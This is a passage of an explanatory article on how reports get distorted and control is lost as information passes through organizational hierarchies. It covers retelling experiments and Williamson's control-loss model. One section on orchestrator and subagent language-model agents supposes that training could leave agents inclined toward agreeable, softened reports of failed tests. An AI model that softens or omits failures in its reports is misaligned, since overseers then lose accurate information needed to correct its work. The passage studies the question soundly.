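# Upward communication distortion and control loss in organizational hierarchies

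## How reports move up a hierarchy

Upward communication distortion is any difference between what a subordinate knew and what a superior hears as reports, warnings and requests move up a hierarchy. Information may be omitted, added or changed, intentionally or not. A related idea is control loss, the share of a superior's intentions that goes unrealized because information and instructions degrade as they pass between levels.

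In a lecture to the American Economic Association, the economist Kenneth Boulding argued that almost all organizational structures tend to give decision-makers false images. The larger and more authoritarian the organization, he said, the more likely the people at its top are to be operating in "purely imaginary worlds" (*The economics of knowledge and the knowledge of economics*, 1966). A year later, Oliver Williamson built a model of control loss on this remark. Much of the later argument is about whether Boulding was right and, if so, why.

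### Why hierarchies have layers

A layer is one level of a hierarchy, and a hierarchy of n layers has n − 1 links between top and bottom. Layers exist because one person can supervise only so many others. Organization theorists use the term "span of control" for the number of subordinates who report directly to one superior.

The classic argument for a narrow span of control comes from V. A. Graicunas's chapter in *Papers on the Science of Administration*, a collection by Gulick, Urwick and colleagues (1937). Graicunas counted the relationships a supervisor has to keep in mind. If Tom supervises Dick and Harry, he has six. He deals with each man alone and with each in the presence of the other, and he has to consider what Dick thinks of Harry and what Harry thinks of Dick. For n subordinates, Graicunas put the total at $n(2^n/2 + n - 1)$. Four subordinates give 44 relationships and five give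 100, so he advised a maximum of five subordinates and preferably four.

Graicunas's formula counts possible relationships but doesn't show that a supervisor must attend to them all. He also assumed the limit on span, supposing that one person can watch at most 12 relationships among subordinates and 28 involving groups, exactly the numbers that four subordinates produce. He allowed an exception for routine work, where subordinates have little to do with one another, and evidence from practice supports it. *Span of Control and Public Organizations* (Meier and Bohte 2003) reports that first-line supervisors in mass production had an average of 50 people each in the British factories Joan Woodward studied. The paper's own data on 678 Texas school districts show wide spans at the bottom and narrow ones above, with 13.8 teachers per administrator but only 2.4 school-level administrators per central-office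 administrator.

The polling firm Gallup put the average number of direct reports per manager in the United States at 12.1 in 2025, up from 10.9 in 2024 (Harter, *Span of Control*). The median manager still has five or six, and a minority of very large teams pulls the average up.

For a given number of staff, the span of control (the number of subordinates per manager) determines how many layers an organization needs. In Meier and Bohte's example, an organization with 600 production staff needs 202 supervisors in five layers above the staff at a span of four, and 150 supervisors in four layers at a span of five. Widening the span therefore saves salaries and removes a layer that information must pass through. But a manager with a dozen subordinates cannot give each of them as much time as a manager with six can, as Fortune (2026) points out in an article on the current fashion for flat structures.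 *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) describes the same trade-off in terms of information. Fewer layers mean fewer handovers at which a message can go wrong, but each superior has less time to get any one message right. According to the paper, the net effect can go either way.

### What travels up and what travels down

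Subordinates send data, warnings and requests for decisions up the hierarchy, while managers send down instructions and the reasons for them, rules, feedback on performance and persuasion about the organization's goals. The textbook chapter *Formal Communication Networks* gives Daniel Katz and Robert Kahn's standard 1966 list of what subordinates report on: themselves, their coworkers, the organization's procedures and the task at hand. Reports on the task are the most common. Dennis Tourish and Paul Robson later added criticism of management's goals and behavior to the list. Researchers use "voice" to mean raising a problem or suggestion with someone who could act on it, and "silence" to mean keeping quiet when one could have spoken up.

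Much of this reporting follows no written rule. The same chapter describes a hospital whose head of risk management had to send the chief executive a monthly report on accidents. She also e-mailed him whenever an accident happened. When she went on leave, her stand-in followed the manual and, without hiding anything, sent only the monthly report. The chief executive, who had come to depend on her habit of e-mailing him, was furious to learn of a month's accidents all at once.

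A hierarchy could not work if everybody passed on everything. Suppose a firm has 100 technicians and a span of five. It then has 20 team leads, four managers and one director, which makes four layers and three links. If each technician writes one page a week and nobody cuts anything, a team lead reads five pages, a manager 25 and the director 100. If every lead and manager condenses what comes in to a single page, the director reads four, and the leads and managers decide which 96 pages' worth to leave out.

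Filtering is the choice of what to pass upward and what to hold back. Some authors use the word more narrowly. The textbook section *Barriers to Effective Communication*, for instance, reserves it for senders who purposely manipulate information so that the receiver will see it more favorably. The broad sense is more useful here because it doesn't assume intent.

Barndt (1981), in *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, gathered figures from two role-playing studies in which the experimenters knew exactly what information each subordinate held. In a study set in research and development projects, subordinates passed up 54 percent of their information in one experiment and 65 percent in another. People playing managers in a personnel department passed up 73 percent. Participants left out between 23 and 37 percent of the items that independent judges had marked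 as important beforehand, and about a sixth of what the project subordinates passed up was unimportant. The percentages are a rough guide at best, because real subordinates have more at stake than participants in a laboratory exercise and more time to correct an omission. They do suggest that people filter imperfectly even over a single link in the hierarchy.

Part of the reason is that the person filtering a report often cannot tell what matters. Barndt notes that project team members typically lack knowledge of the whole project, so they cannot know what has just become important to someone above them.

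### One fault report through four layers

A constructed example makes the kinds of change easier to see. In the firm of 100 technicians, one of them tests 40 parts from a supplier, ten from each of four deliveries. She finds cracks in three. All three come from the same delivery, so the fault rate there is three in ten, and she suspects that the supplier changed its material. The director will shortly decide whether to start assembly with these parts. This is what happens to her finding:

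| Link | Message passed up | Kind of change |
|---|---|---|
| Technician to team lead | "3 of 40 parts cracked, 37 passed." | Omission |
| Team lead to manager | "Parts test: 92.5% passed, minor defects under review." | Summary and softening |
| Manager to director | "Testing is on track." | Reinterpretation |

The technician leaves out the delivery because the form has no field for it, and she plans to mention it to her team lead when they next talk. He has to cover five technicians in one page, so he summarizes her count as a percentage. He also softens "cracked" to "minor defects", which keeps the facts roughly the same but makes them less alarming. The manager takes "under review" to mean that somebody is dealing with the problem. The director always asks her whether testing will finish on schedule, so she reports on dates instead of parts.

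The director takes "on track" to mean that the parts are fine and orders assembly to begin. Everyone below carries out the order, and cracked parts go into the product. This is control loss, because the director wanted a product made of sound parts and did not get one, even though nobody disobeyed. Nobody quite lied either, though "minor defects" is probably the hardest phrase in the chain to defend, and even that might be an honest guess by someone who never saw the cracks.

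### Where the explanations part

Organization theorists would read this small story in at least six ways:

- Every retelling changes a message, so the finding would have lost detail even among people with nothing to hide. Psychologists study this with serial reproduction, an experiment in which each person retells a message received from the person before.
- Losses multiply from link to link, as in Williamson's model, so the trouble lies in having four layers.
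- Layers condense information that no director could read raw, and a well-run hierarchy can do this without losing control. On this reading the firm has a bad reporting form and a careless manager, and its layers are innocent.
- The team lead wants a promotion, and cracked parts on his watch would count against him.
- People dislike delivering bad news even when it cannot hurt them. Psychologists call the tendency to delay, soften or withhold it the mum effect.
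- The quality of a report depends on who will decide. If the team lead would rather keep the supplier than the director would with the same facts, there is a preference gap between them, and he has reason to be vague as long as the decision is hers. The director holds formal authority, the recognized right to decide, but real authority, effective control over the decision, may lie with whoever knows about the cracks.

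Several of these can be true at once, but they conflict on three questions. The answers affect what a firm would do to find out about its cracked parts.

Information loss may build up with each layer of a hierarchy. If each handover removes a share of what is left, cutting out the manager should leave the director better informed. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn think this buildup is close to unavoidable. They divide a handover into four steps (the sender formulates the message and transmits it, then the receiver takes it in and remembers it) and expect some alteration at each. The opposing view is that people check what they receive and can correct earlier losses. If the manager had telephoned the technician, for example, the manager would have recovered the detail about the delivery.

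If distortion needs a motive, the firm should change what it rewards and punishes. Otherwise, better rewards will leave most of the problem in place, and attaching the technician's original note to every summary would do more good. Survey answers reported in *Formal Communication Networks* support both views. Fear of consequences had kept 20 percent of employees, by their own admission, from making suggestions about ordinary problems, and 25 percent withheld information simply to avoid wasting time. Because employees can report only what they notice and are willing to admit, these answers don't show how much information a team lead loses without knowing it.

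A skip-level channel lets information pass between people two or more layers apart without going through the layers between them. A direct line from technician to director should remove most of the distortion if retelling causes it. But if fear is the cause, the technician may still report very little, since the director has more power over the technician's career than the team lead has. A direct line can also shift real authority upward, because the team lead no longer controls what the director knows, and the team lead may then put less effort into finding things out.

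### Agents that delegate to other agents

These explanations are hard to separate in people, because employees have memories, careers, feelings and preferences all at once. Some hierarchies now consist of software. A language model is a program that has learned from large amounts of text to produce text in response to text. A language-model agent is a language model working on a task through software that runs it repeatedly, lets it use tools such as a search engine or a code editor, and feeds the results back to it. An orchestrator is an agent that splits a task and delegates the parts to subagents, each of which does one part and reports back.

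The reasons for this arrangement resemble those for layers in human organizations. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so an orchestrator commonly receives a subagent's closing report without the full record of its steps. A case similar to the cracked parts is a subagent that runs 40 tests on a piece of software and finds that three fail. The subagent writes a summary for the orchestrator, and the orchestrator writes a shorter one for the person who asked. Counting that person as the top layer, the hierarchy has three layers and two links.

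Such a subagent has no career. It draws no pay and does not live through a promotion or dismissal. A company may retrain or retire a model whose reports mislead people, but the subagent that wrote a particular report does not go on to a worse job because of it. Training could still push agents toward agreeable reports, since developers reward some outputs over others, and this could leave habits that look like an employee's caution.

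Each comparison between people and agents therefore depends on whether an agent has what the mechanism requires. Serial reproduction requires a message and a series of retellers, which a chain of agents supplies. Career caution requires someone who expects to bear the consequences of a report. A subagent does not at first seem to expect this, so the comparison holds only if training has left it with something that has the same effect. The mum effect requires discomfort, or at least a disposition that acts like it. A preference gap requires only that the outcome a subagent's behavior tends toward differ from the one its orchestrator or user would want.

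If agents without careers produce reports as rosy as the team lead's, then careers are not necessary for rosy reports. But the test can't rule out that the team lead was thinking of his promotion.

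## The view that every retelling changes the message

A team lead with no thought of promotion can still misunderstand or forget part of what a technician tells him without noticing. The manager who reads his report can't tell which parts came from the technician and which from the team lead, so she passes on his errors along with her own. On this view, limited memory and attention are enough to distort a message that goes through a chain of people, even if nobody has a motive to distort it.

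If this view is right, people should distort messages even when they gain nothing from it, and they should believe that they have reported accurately. These two predictions distinguish the view from explanations based on careers or discomfort. For about a century, psychologists have been running experiments that bear on both.

### Bartlett's chains

The British psychologist Frederic Bartlett published his first experiments on retold folk stories in 1920 and a fuller set in his book *Remembering* (1932). He adapted his method, serial reproduction, from the parlor game Russian Scandal, in which players whisper a message along a line. One person read a passage twice, waited 15 to 30 minutes and wrote it down from memory. The next person did the same with that version. Bartlett used folk stories, descriptions, arguments, newspaper reports and drawings.

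Bartlett's best-known text was "The War of the Ghosts", a Native American story of about 330 words. Two young men go to hunt seals, and a war party takes one of them along to a battle. He hears that he has been hit but feels nothing, and he decides that his companions are ghosts. The next morning something black comes out of his mouth and he dies. Bartlett chose the story because it came from a culture very different from his subjects' own. As they retold it, the ghosts dropped out, hunting became fishing, and the story became a fairly ordinary tale of a fight and a death.

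Retellings of familiar material were almost as inaccurate. Bartlett gave a newspaper account of a cricket match to a group of mostly former public-school boys who followed the sport, and he reported having good reason to expect very accurate results. They made almost every error he could think of. In another chain, eighteen people redrew a sketch of an owl, each working from the previous copy, and the last drawing was recognizably a cat, a change that small errors in each copy could produce.

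Williamson relied on these experiments in building his model of control loss, and van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reprint the passage he quoted from Bartlett. According to Bartlett, descriptions turn into their opposites, names and numbers rarely survive more than a few reproductions, and people reverse opinions and conclusions. The subjects "may be very well satisfied with their efforts" and think they have left out only unessential matters.

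### Three processes and a longer list

Gordon Allport and Leo Postman ran experiments, reported in *The Psychology of Rumor* (1947), in which one person described a picture to a second who could not see it, the second told a third, and so on. They sorted the changes into three processes. In "levelling", the account gets shorter and loses detail. In "sharpening", the few details that remain become more prominent. In "assimilation", tellers fit the account to their own expectations, habits and prejudices. One picture showed a white man holding a razor and talking to a Black man on a subway train. In more than half of the chains that used it, at least one teller put the razor in the Black man's hand.

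In the story of the cracked parts, leaving out the delivery is levelling, putting the pass rate first is sharpening, and the manager's interpretation of "under review" is assimilation.

Donald Campbell extended the list in *Systematic Error on the Part of Human Links in Communication Systems* (1958). He treated a person who relays messages as a component with characteristic faults, and searched the psychological literature for errors in a predictable direction. People shorten messages, losing more from the middle than from the beginning or the end. They also make a new message resemble earlier ones and change it to fit what they expect or already believe. Campbell included a tendency to shape messages to please the receiver, which does look like a motive, but most of the errors on his list would affect even someone who only wanted to pass the message on. A receiver who knows the direction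 of an error can try to correct for it.

### How much a chain loses

Bartlett mostly reported examples, and later researchers measured the losses. In *Message Distortion in Information Cascades*, Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West (2019) asked whether a summary of a summary loses more than a single summary of the same length, a question that applies directly to management reports.

They took 16 abstracts of medical papers, each about 2,000 characters long, and paid online workers to shorten them in steps to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and finally 64 characters. In the chains, each worker after the first saw only the previous worker's summary. In the control condition, workers shortened the original abstract directly to the target length. Each abstract had eight chains and, at each length, eight control summaries. Other workers then judged how well each summary captured the main facts of the abstract.

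Any 64-character summary loses a great deal, but the chains lost more than the controls, and the damage was worst for a paper's outcomes and conclusion. The share of conclusions that survived intact was over 15 percentage points lower in the chains. Details about the participants survived comparatively well. At the shortest length, these made up 29 percent of the intact facts in the chains and 14 percent in the controls, while conclusions made up 4 percent in the chains and 13 percent in the controls. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers had a higher risk of death before the researchers accounted for smoking and a lower risk afterward. The final summary in one chain contradicted this conclusion.

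The workers had the text in front of them as they wrote, so forgetting can't explain the result, and they had no obvious reason to slant a summary. They lacked space and perhaps understanding, roughly like a team lead who has one page to cover five technicians. Workers who knew more about the subject lost fewer facts when they summarized the original abstract, but not significantly fewer when they summarized someone else's summary. If the same holds in firms, an expert director who reads only summaries gets little benefit from her expertise.

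A good summary can also improve the next one. When Horta Ribeiro and colleagues looked only at summaries written from the best summary at the previous step, most kinds of fact survived at least as well as in the controls. A clear 500-character text is easier to shorten than a page of jargon. The conclusion still survived less well, which is a problem because it is usually what a director wants.

More is lost when people work from memory. In *Bartlett revisited*, Roediger and colleagues (2014) used lists of related words that all point to a word missing from the list, such as "bed", "rest" and "dream", which lead many people to recall "sleep". The number of correct words stayed constant when the same person recalled a list several times, but fell markedly when each person recalled the previous person's version. The missing word turned up at a steady rate under both procedures, so it made up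 a growing share of what people recalled as a list passed from person to person. This suggests that a plausible error can persist through retelling even as accurate details are lost.

Moussaïd, Brighton and Gaissmaier (2015), in *The amplification of risk in experimental diffusion chains*, came closer to ordinary talk. They set up 15 chains of up to ten people. The first person in each chain read press articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, an antibacterial agent, and then discussed them freely with the second, who talked to the third, and so on. In one typical chain the first conversation contained 30 pieces of information. Thirteen of these reached the second conversation and three reached the last, and all three had changed on the way. Participants also introduced seven new pieces, two of which lasted to the end. (People add more in retelling a story than the chatbot ChatGPT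 does, according to *Humans create more novelty than ChatGPT when asked to retell a story*.)

The messages in different chains also became less alike with retelling. At the first position, on average, 53 percent of the content of one chain's message was missing from another's. By the tenth position, the average was 87 percent.

### Random error and drift

If chains produce different versions of a message, a director can reduce random error by averaging reports from several of them, since errors in one chain tend to cancel errors in another. Averaging does not remove drift, because tellers in every chain change the message in the same direction, usually towards what they already believe.

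A constructed calculation shows the difference. Suppose the technician finds a fault rate of $x_0 = 30$ percent in a delivery, and everybody above her expects $p = 10$ percent. Each teller moves the figure a fraction $s$ of the way towards that expectation and also makes a random slip $e$, which is as likely to be up as down:

$$x_{k+1} = x_k + s(p - x_k) + e_k$$

With $s = 0.25$, the average figure after three retellings is $p + (1-s)^3(x_0 - p)$, or about 18.4 percent. If the slips have a standard deviation of four points, single chains will scatter around 18.4 with a standard deviation of about five and a half points, and the average of 25 separate chains will scatter by only about one point. The director can be much more confident in that average, but it is still more than 11 points too low. More chains of the same kind won't correct this error, so she needs tellers with different expectations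 or the original test results.

The triclosan experiment contains evidence of drift. Participants who thought the substance dangerous tended to drop reassuring statements and play up alarming ones, and those who thought it safe tended to do the opposite. The correlation was a modest 0.25, and because Moussaïd and colleagues measured these opinions after the conversations, it doesn't by itself show that opinion shaped the message. Listeners' opinions also moved towards the slant of what they heard, with a correlation of 0.55. The two effects can reinforce each other, because a slanted message shifts the listener's opinion and the listener then slants the next message.

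Moussaïd and colleagues simulated this loop. After 50 retellings the message was usually strongly one-sided, even if it had started neutral and the tellers had leaned only slightly one way. A neutral message among neutral tellers could also end up at either extreme, because the loop amplified early random changes. In that case averaging several chains would help, since different chains go to opposite extremes, but anyone who relied on a single chain would be badly misled.

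Drift may take several links to appear. *How can you capture cultural dynamics?* describes a chain experiment with a story in which some details fitted gender stereotypes and others went against them. The first and second tellers reproduced the details that went against the stereotypes, and the stereotypical details survived better only later in the chain. A firm with three links might therefore have less drift than a laboratory chain of ten, though it would still lose detail from the first link on.

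The usual complaint about reports to management is that they grow more positive, and retelling alone does not easily explain this. In the triclosan chains, alarming statements survived better than reassuring ones. Jagiello and Hills (2018), in *Bad News Has Wings*, found that written messages about nuclear energy also grew more negative as people passed them on. Retelling could still make reports more positive if managers expect their projects to go well, because messages drift toward what people expect. But that shared optimism would itself need explaining, and career incentives are one possible explanation.

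### Records, questions and stakes

The main objection to this evidence is that an organization differs from a line of strangers reproducing a text. Employees have written records, can go back and ask, and may face serious consequences for mistakes. Bartlett himself conceded that writing out a story one has read is very different from telling it to listeners, although Williamson, in citing him, called the experiments oral. Allport and Postman pointed out that in ordinary life a listener can cross-question his informant but seldom does. People outside the laboratory also hear things from more than one source. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs* cites an experiment in which learning once from each of two people led to better transmission than learning twice from the same person.

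Telling people to be accurate helps somewhat. In a later experiment, 16 chains of five students retold "The War of the Ghosts" and a familiar urban legend in writing. Half the chains were told to be as exact as in a statement to the police, and half to write as if for a friend. Over the whole chain, the strict instructions raised the share of details reproduced from about 20 percent to 25 percent, and the share of broad themes from 55 percent to 64 percent. The advantage in details was gone by the fourth retelling, though it would have lasted through the three links in the firm with the cracked parts. Strict instructions improved recall of the urban legend but not of the ghost story, so demanding accuracy may help least with the unusual findings that a director most needs to hear about.

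Questions also help. Tan and Fay (2011) found that chains passed on information more accurately when teller and listener could interact. But interaction has limits, since participants in the triclosan chains talked freely and still lost most of the content. A listener can ask only about something she suspects is missing. The manager who has never heard about separate deliveries has no reason to ask which one the cracked parts came from.

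Written notes make a much larger difference, at least for lists of facts. In *An experimental comparison of handover methods* (2007), Bhabra and colleagues had doctors pass information about 12 fictional patients through five successive handovers. By word of mouth alone, 2.5 percent of the information survived, compared with 85.5 percent with note-taking and 99 percent with a printed sheet. However, these doctors did not have to condense the facts. The workers who summarized medical abstracts lost information even with the full text in front of them, because they had to shorten it.

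Another remedy is to go back to the original, which Jagiello and Hills tested. They ran 14 chains of eight positions, half on nuclear energy and half on food additives, and split each chain into two branches at the sixth position. The participant on one branch saw only the previous message, while the participant on the other also saw the articles that the first person had read. Access to the articles cut the rate of distorted statements from 61 to 20 percent, but it did not return the proportion of negative statements about nuclear energy to its original level. With only seven chains on that topic, Jagiello and Hills cannot rule out a partial correction. Still, their result suggests that attaching the technician's note to every summary would do more to correct factual errors than to undo a slant the reader has already picked up.

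Receivers can sometimes restore missing details without any record of them. In one experiment, subjects passed the simplified version from the end of a chain through the chain again, and their reconstruction came close to the original. This presumably works when the missing details are predictable. Someone told only that "testing is on track" could not work out that three parts from one delivery had cracked.

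Studies of hospital handovers suggest that high stakes alone don't prevent the loss of information. *Impact of Education on Trauma Patients’ Handover Quality* compared 26 shift handovers before staff had training and a checklist with 26 afterwards. Staff failed to hand over 18 percent of patients at all before the change and 6 percent afterwards, while the average handover lengthened from 1.22 to 1.58 minutes. In *ISOBAR Implementation for Patient Handover*, physicians in a children's emergency department remembered 16 percent more key information 15 minutes after a handover once ambulance crews used a fixed format. The better procedures seem to have reduced losses, although before-and-after comparisons can't exclude other causes. Both trials measured a single handover, so they don't show how much of the gain would remain after three in a row.

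## The view that control shrinks with each added layer

A hospital handover crosses one link, but in the firm with 100 technicians, a finding crosses three links to reach the director, and her order in response crosses the same three on its way down. Williamson worked out how the losses at each link add up and concluded that they limit how large a firm can profitably grow.

### Control as a fraction

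In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, Williamson (1967) defined control ($a$) as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively fulfills. If a manager wants ten things done and her team lead does nine of them as she intended, $a$ is 0.9 and the control loss between them is 0.1.

Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reprint his reasoning at length. He imagined a firm that has already gained what it can from specialization and whose top executive has no time to spare. If the firm adds a layer, information about the shop floor is retold once more, with the kind of losses Bartlett found. The executive also has new parts of the firm to follow, and she can learn about them only by accepting less detail about the old ones. Her instructions get worse too, because she has more people to direct and her instructions pass through one more layer.

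Williamson held that control loss occurs even when subordinates completely share their superiors' goals, and that conflicting goals make it worse.

He also assumed that losses accumulate, so nobody further down repairs an instruction that a manager in the middle has garbled. If 90 percent of the instructions survive the first link and 95 percent of those survive the second, 85.5 percent reach the worker. When every link has the same $a$, a hierarchy of $n$ layers leaves

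$$A = a^{n-1}$$

where $A$ is the share of the top's intentions that the bottom layer fulfills. At $a = 0.9$, the firm with 100 technicians and three links keeps 73 percent.

A constant $a$ is a simplification that may exaggerate the loss at later links. In the typical triclosan chain, the first handover lost more information than all the later ones combined. A message that has already lost its complications is probably easier to pass on.

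The formula can be used to compare tall and flat structures. Suppose a firm has 625 production workers. With a span of control of 5, it needs 156 managers in four layers above the workers, so there are four links. At $a = 0.9$, the workers fulfill $0.9^4$, or about 66 percent, of what the top manager intends. With a span of 25, the firm needs only 26 managers and has two links, so the workers fulfill 81 percent.

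But control per link will probably fall when each manager has 25 subordinates. One wide link replaces two narrow ones, so the flat structure keeps more control only while control per wide link stays above $0.9^2 = 0.81$. If it drops to 0.75, the flat firm keeps 56 percent and the tall one keeps more, though the tall firm still pays 130 more managers. Williamson developed a version of the model in which $a$ depends on the average span.

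### How many layers pay

If control loss were the only consideration, a firm would do best with no layers. To find the most profitable number of layers, Williamson weighed the loss against what a larger firm can earn.

Suppose each manager has $s$ subordinates. The firm then has one person at the top and $s^{n-1}$ production workers at the bottom. Let one unit of output be what a worker produces when he fulfills all of the top person's intentions. Each worker fulfills only a fraction $a^{n-1}$ of them, so the firm's output is $(as)^{n-1}$. Each unit sells at a price $P$ and costs $r$ in materials and other non-wage expenses, so it brings in $P - r$ before wages.

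A production worker earns $w_0$, and people in each higher layer earn $\beta$ times as much as those just below them. Adding up the layers from the bottom gives the wage bill:

$$w_0 s^{n-1}\left(1 + \frac{\beta}{s} + \frac{\beta^2}{s^2} + \dots\right) \approx w_0\,\frac{s^n}{s-\beta}$$

The approximation treats the series as endless, which makes little difference once a firm has several layers. Profit is therefore

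$$\pi(n) = (P-r)(as)^{n-1} - w_0\,\frac{s^n}{s-\beta}$$

An extra layer multiplies the wage bill by $s$ but output only by $as$. With a span of 7 and $a = 0.9$, wages grow sevenfold and output 6.3-fold, so wages must eventually overtake revenue, however profitable the firm was when small. To find the best point before that happens, set the derivative of profit with respect to $n$ to zero:

$$(P-r)(as)^{n-1}\ln(as) = w_0\,\frac{s^n}{s-\beta}\,\ln s$$

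Dividing both sides by $(P-r)\,s^{n-1}\ln(as)$ isolates the control that remains at the bottom:

$$a^{n-1} = \frac{w_0}{P-r}\cdot\frac{s}{s-\beta}\cdot\frac{\ln s}{\ln(as)}$$

Taking logarithms then gives the optimal number of layers:

$$n^* = 1 + \frac{1}{\ln a}\left[\ln\frac{w_0}{P-r} + \ln\frac{s}{s-\beta} + \ln\frac{\ln s}{\ln(as)}\right]$$

(This requires $as > 1$. Otherwise a larger firm would produce less than a smaller one.)

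The left side of the second-to-last equation shrinks with every added layer, and the right side is a threshold. The firm should keep growing until control at the bottom has fallen to that threshold.

The factor $w_0/(P-r)$ is a worker's wage divided by what the worker would bring in under perfect control. If labor is expensive or the margin on each unit is thin, the threshold is high and the firm should stay small. The factor $s/(s-\beta)$ accounts for managers' pay. With a span of 7 and a wage ratio of 1.5, it is about 1.27, so managers' pay adds about 27 percent to the production wage bill. This overhead falls with wider spans and rises with steeper pay scales.

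If $w_0/(P-r)$ is one third, these two factors together come to 0.42, so the firm breaks even when 42 percent of the top's intentions are fulfilled at the bottom. The last factor, $\ln s/\ln(as)$, is slightly above one, so growth should stop a little before that point. The term $1/\ln a$ outside the brackets reflects how fast control decays. The closer $a$ is to 1, the more layers the firm can add before it reaches the threshold.

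The optimum is very sensitive to $a$. The following figures use the same span, wage ratio and relative wage throughout:

| Control per link | Optimal $n^*$ | Best whole number of layers | Production workers | Control left at the bottom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 8.6 | 8 | 823,543 | 48% |
| 0.85 | 5.7 | 6 | 16,807 | 44% |
| 0.80 | 4.3 | 4 | 343 | 51% |

When control per link falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the most profitable firm size falls from more than 800,000 production workers to 343. In every row, the most profitable firm leaves roughly half of what top management wants unfulfilled. Control loss on this scale therefore does not prove bad management, because a smaller firm with better control would earn less.

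The result depends on control loss, not on the cost of managers. *Optimal Hierarchies in Firms* (Goubko and Mishin, 2008) contrasts Williamson with Martin Beckmann, who showed in 1960 that administrative wages rise roughly in proportion to a firm's size and so cannot limit it. Williamson's formula gives the same result with no control loss ($a = 1$). In the example, each production worker would then bring in more than the combined cost of that worker and a share of the managers, and each added layer would multiply profit by about seven, without limit.

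Williamson's limit therefore matters in practice only if $a$ is well below 1. The experiment on doctors' handovers gives some idea of the possible range. If the same proportion of information was lost at each of the five handovers, about 0.48 survived each one by word of mouth and 0.97 with notes. At $a = 0.97$, the optimum in the example rises to more than 28 layers, which would require far more workers than there are people on Earth. Real values of $a$ should be lower than 0.97, because control also depends on whether managers draw the right conclusions from what they are told and whether subordinates carry out orders as intended. The experiment doesn't show how much lower.

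### Reports going up and orders going down

Williamson combined the loss in reports and the loss in instructions into one number, while the economist Anthony Downs, whose work on government bureaus Williamson drew on, treated them separately. In *A Theory of Bureaucracy*, Downs (1964) proposed that officials inevitably distort what they pass to their superiors, and that under many common conditions these distortions build up from level to level. People at the top of a tall hierarchy may then have a picture of the bottom that is too optimistic and too close to their own preconceptions. He separately proposed that officials interpret the orders they receive to suit themselves or their section. If this accumulates, what low-level officials do may have little to do with the goals of those at the top.

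Williamson quoted what Downs called the law of diminishing control, which says that the larger an organization becomes, the weaker the control that those at the top have over its actions. Williamson's formula is about layers rather than size, so it agrees with the law if the span of control stays the same as the organization grows. An organization that grows by widening its spans adds no layers, so the formula predicts a loss of control only if control per link between layers falls.

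Downs and Williamson also differ on motive. Downs assumed that officials pursue their own interests at least part of the time. He published his hypotheses in 1964 and the supporting analysis in *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967). His law could hold because people slant reports and orders on purpose, so evidence for it does not necessarily support Williamson's claim that control would shrink even among people with identical goals.

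Separating upward from downward loss in Williamson's formula shows why the direction matters. Let $u$ be the share of relevant information that survives a link going up, and $d$ the share of an instruction that survives the same link going down, and suppose that $a = ud$. One firm has $u = 0.81$ and $d = 1$, and another has $u = d = 0.9$. Both have $a = 0.81$, so Williamson's model treats them alike. But perfect reporting would raise $a$ to 1 in the first firm, giving it complete control, and only to 0.9 in the second, which would also need to pass on orders more accurately. The firm with the cracked parts is an extreme case of the first kind, since only its reporting failed.

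Econlib's *bureaucratic information gathering*, an article on an economics website, calls the loss in orders "authority leakage", Downs's term, and the loss in reports "information leakage". In its example, a vice president of marketing asks a manager for advice, and the manager consults a team of experts and summarizes what they say. The vice president can't easily clear up a misunderstanding because he never speaks to the experts. The article also gives a reason to accept the leakage. A large bureaucracy gathers more information than any individual could, so its head may know more in total even though each report is less reliable. There should be a best size for a bureaucracy, as in Williamson's model, though the article doesn't calculate one.

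Gordon Tullock, an economist who had spent nine years in the US Foreign Service, gave a similar account of government in *The Politics of Bureaucracy* (1965). In a review for Econlib, Stefanie Haeffele and Anne Hobson report that he used the phrase "whispering down the lane" to describe how orders get muddled on the way down and updates change on the way up. He expected the error to grow exponentially with the number of people in the chain and the complexity of the message.

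Tullock's description of how error grows does not quite match Williamson's formula. In the formula, the share that survives shrinks exponentially, but the share lost can never exceed one, and each link adds less to it than the link before. At $a = 0.9$, the loss is 10 percent after one link, 19 after two, 27 after three and 34 after four. For error to accelerate, later links would have to be worse than earlier ones, perhaps because people build on mistakes they have inherited. The triclosan chain doesn't seem to fit that pattern, since its losses were heavy early on.

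Tullock drew a different lesson from Williamson's, that some tasks require more coordination than a hierarchy large enough to perform them can achieve. He advised against setting up organizations that need perfect coordination to succeed. Suppose a task fails unless workers fulfill 80 percent of what those at the top intend. At $a = 0.9$ the hierarchy can have only two links, which at a span of 5 means 25 production workers. If the task needs 500, this hierarchy cannot perform it at any budget. The agency would have to widen its spans without losing control, improve each link or divide the task among bodies that don't need to coordinate. Tullock favored local government and markets for this reason. For hierarchies, he suggested limiting them to work that is easy to supervise, inspecting work at random or accepting some employee autonomy.

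### Strengthening the links

*Reducing Control Loss in Organizations* (1984) uses a later version of Williamson's model to simulate three remedies in hierarchies of 3 to 11 layers. The remedies are mentoring, close ties between superiors and individual subordinates, and a dual hierarchy, in which a second chain of authority runs beside the first. The simulations also cover cases in which control deteriorates from one level to the next.

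Close ties are found to suit organizations of any size. Dual hierarchies suit small organizations and those with high staff turnover, while mentoring suits large ones and those with low turnover, presumably because mentors need years to be of much use.

Under the basic formula, a remedy's value depends on the number of layers. Raising $a$ from 0.9 to 0.95 at every link lifts overall control from 81 to 90 percent in a hierarchy of three layers, but from 35 to 60 percent in one of eleven. The taller organization gains much more, though it also has more links to improve.

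The paper also concludes that control has to be uniformly high throughout an organization when its units depend on one another's work. Because control is multiplied across links, lowering just one link to 0.5 in a chain of four links at 0.9 reduces overall control from 66 to 36 percent. These results apply to a real firm only as far as Williamson's model describes it.

### Losing control over time

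In Williamson's model, control depends on the number of layers but doesn't change over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn dropped this assumption in 2015 and claimed that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable, meaning that its head knows too little to work out what has gone wrong and so cannot fix it.

The simulation models a single link between a boss and a worker, under conditions that ought to favor control. The boss is extremely intelligent and starts with perfect information. The worker is honest and obedient, and nothing changes around them. But the boss has to ask for information, and the quality of her questions depends on what she already knows. A gap in her knowledge leads to a poor question, which gets a less useful answer and widens the gap.

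In the program they published, the central step amounts to

$$x_{k+1} = \min\left[(1-g_k)\,x_k^{1.2} + 0.003,\; 1\right]$$

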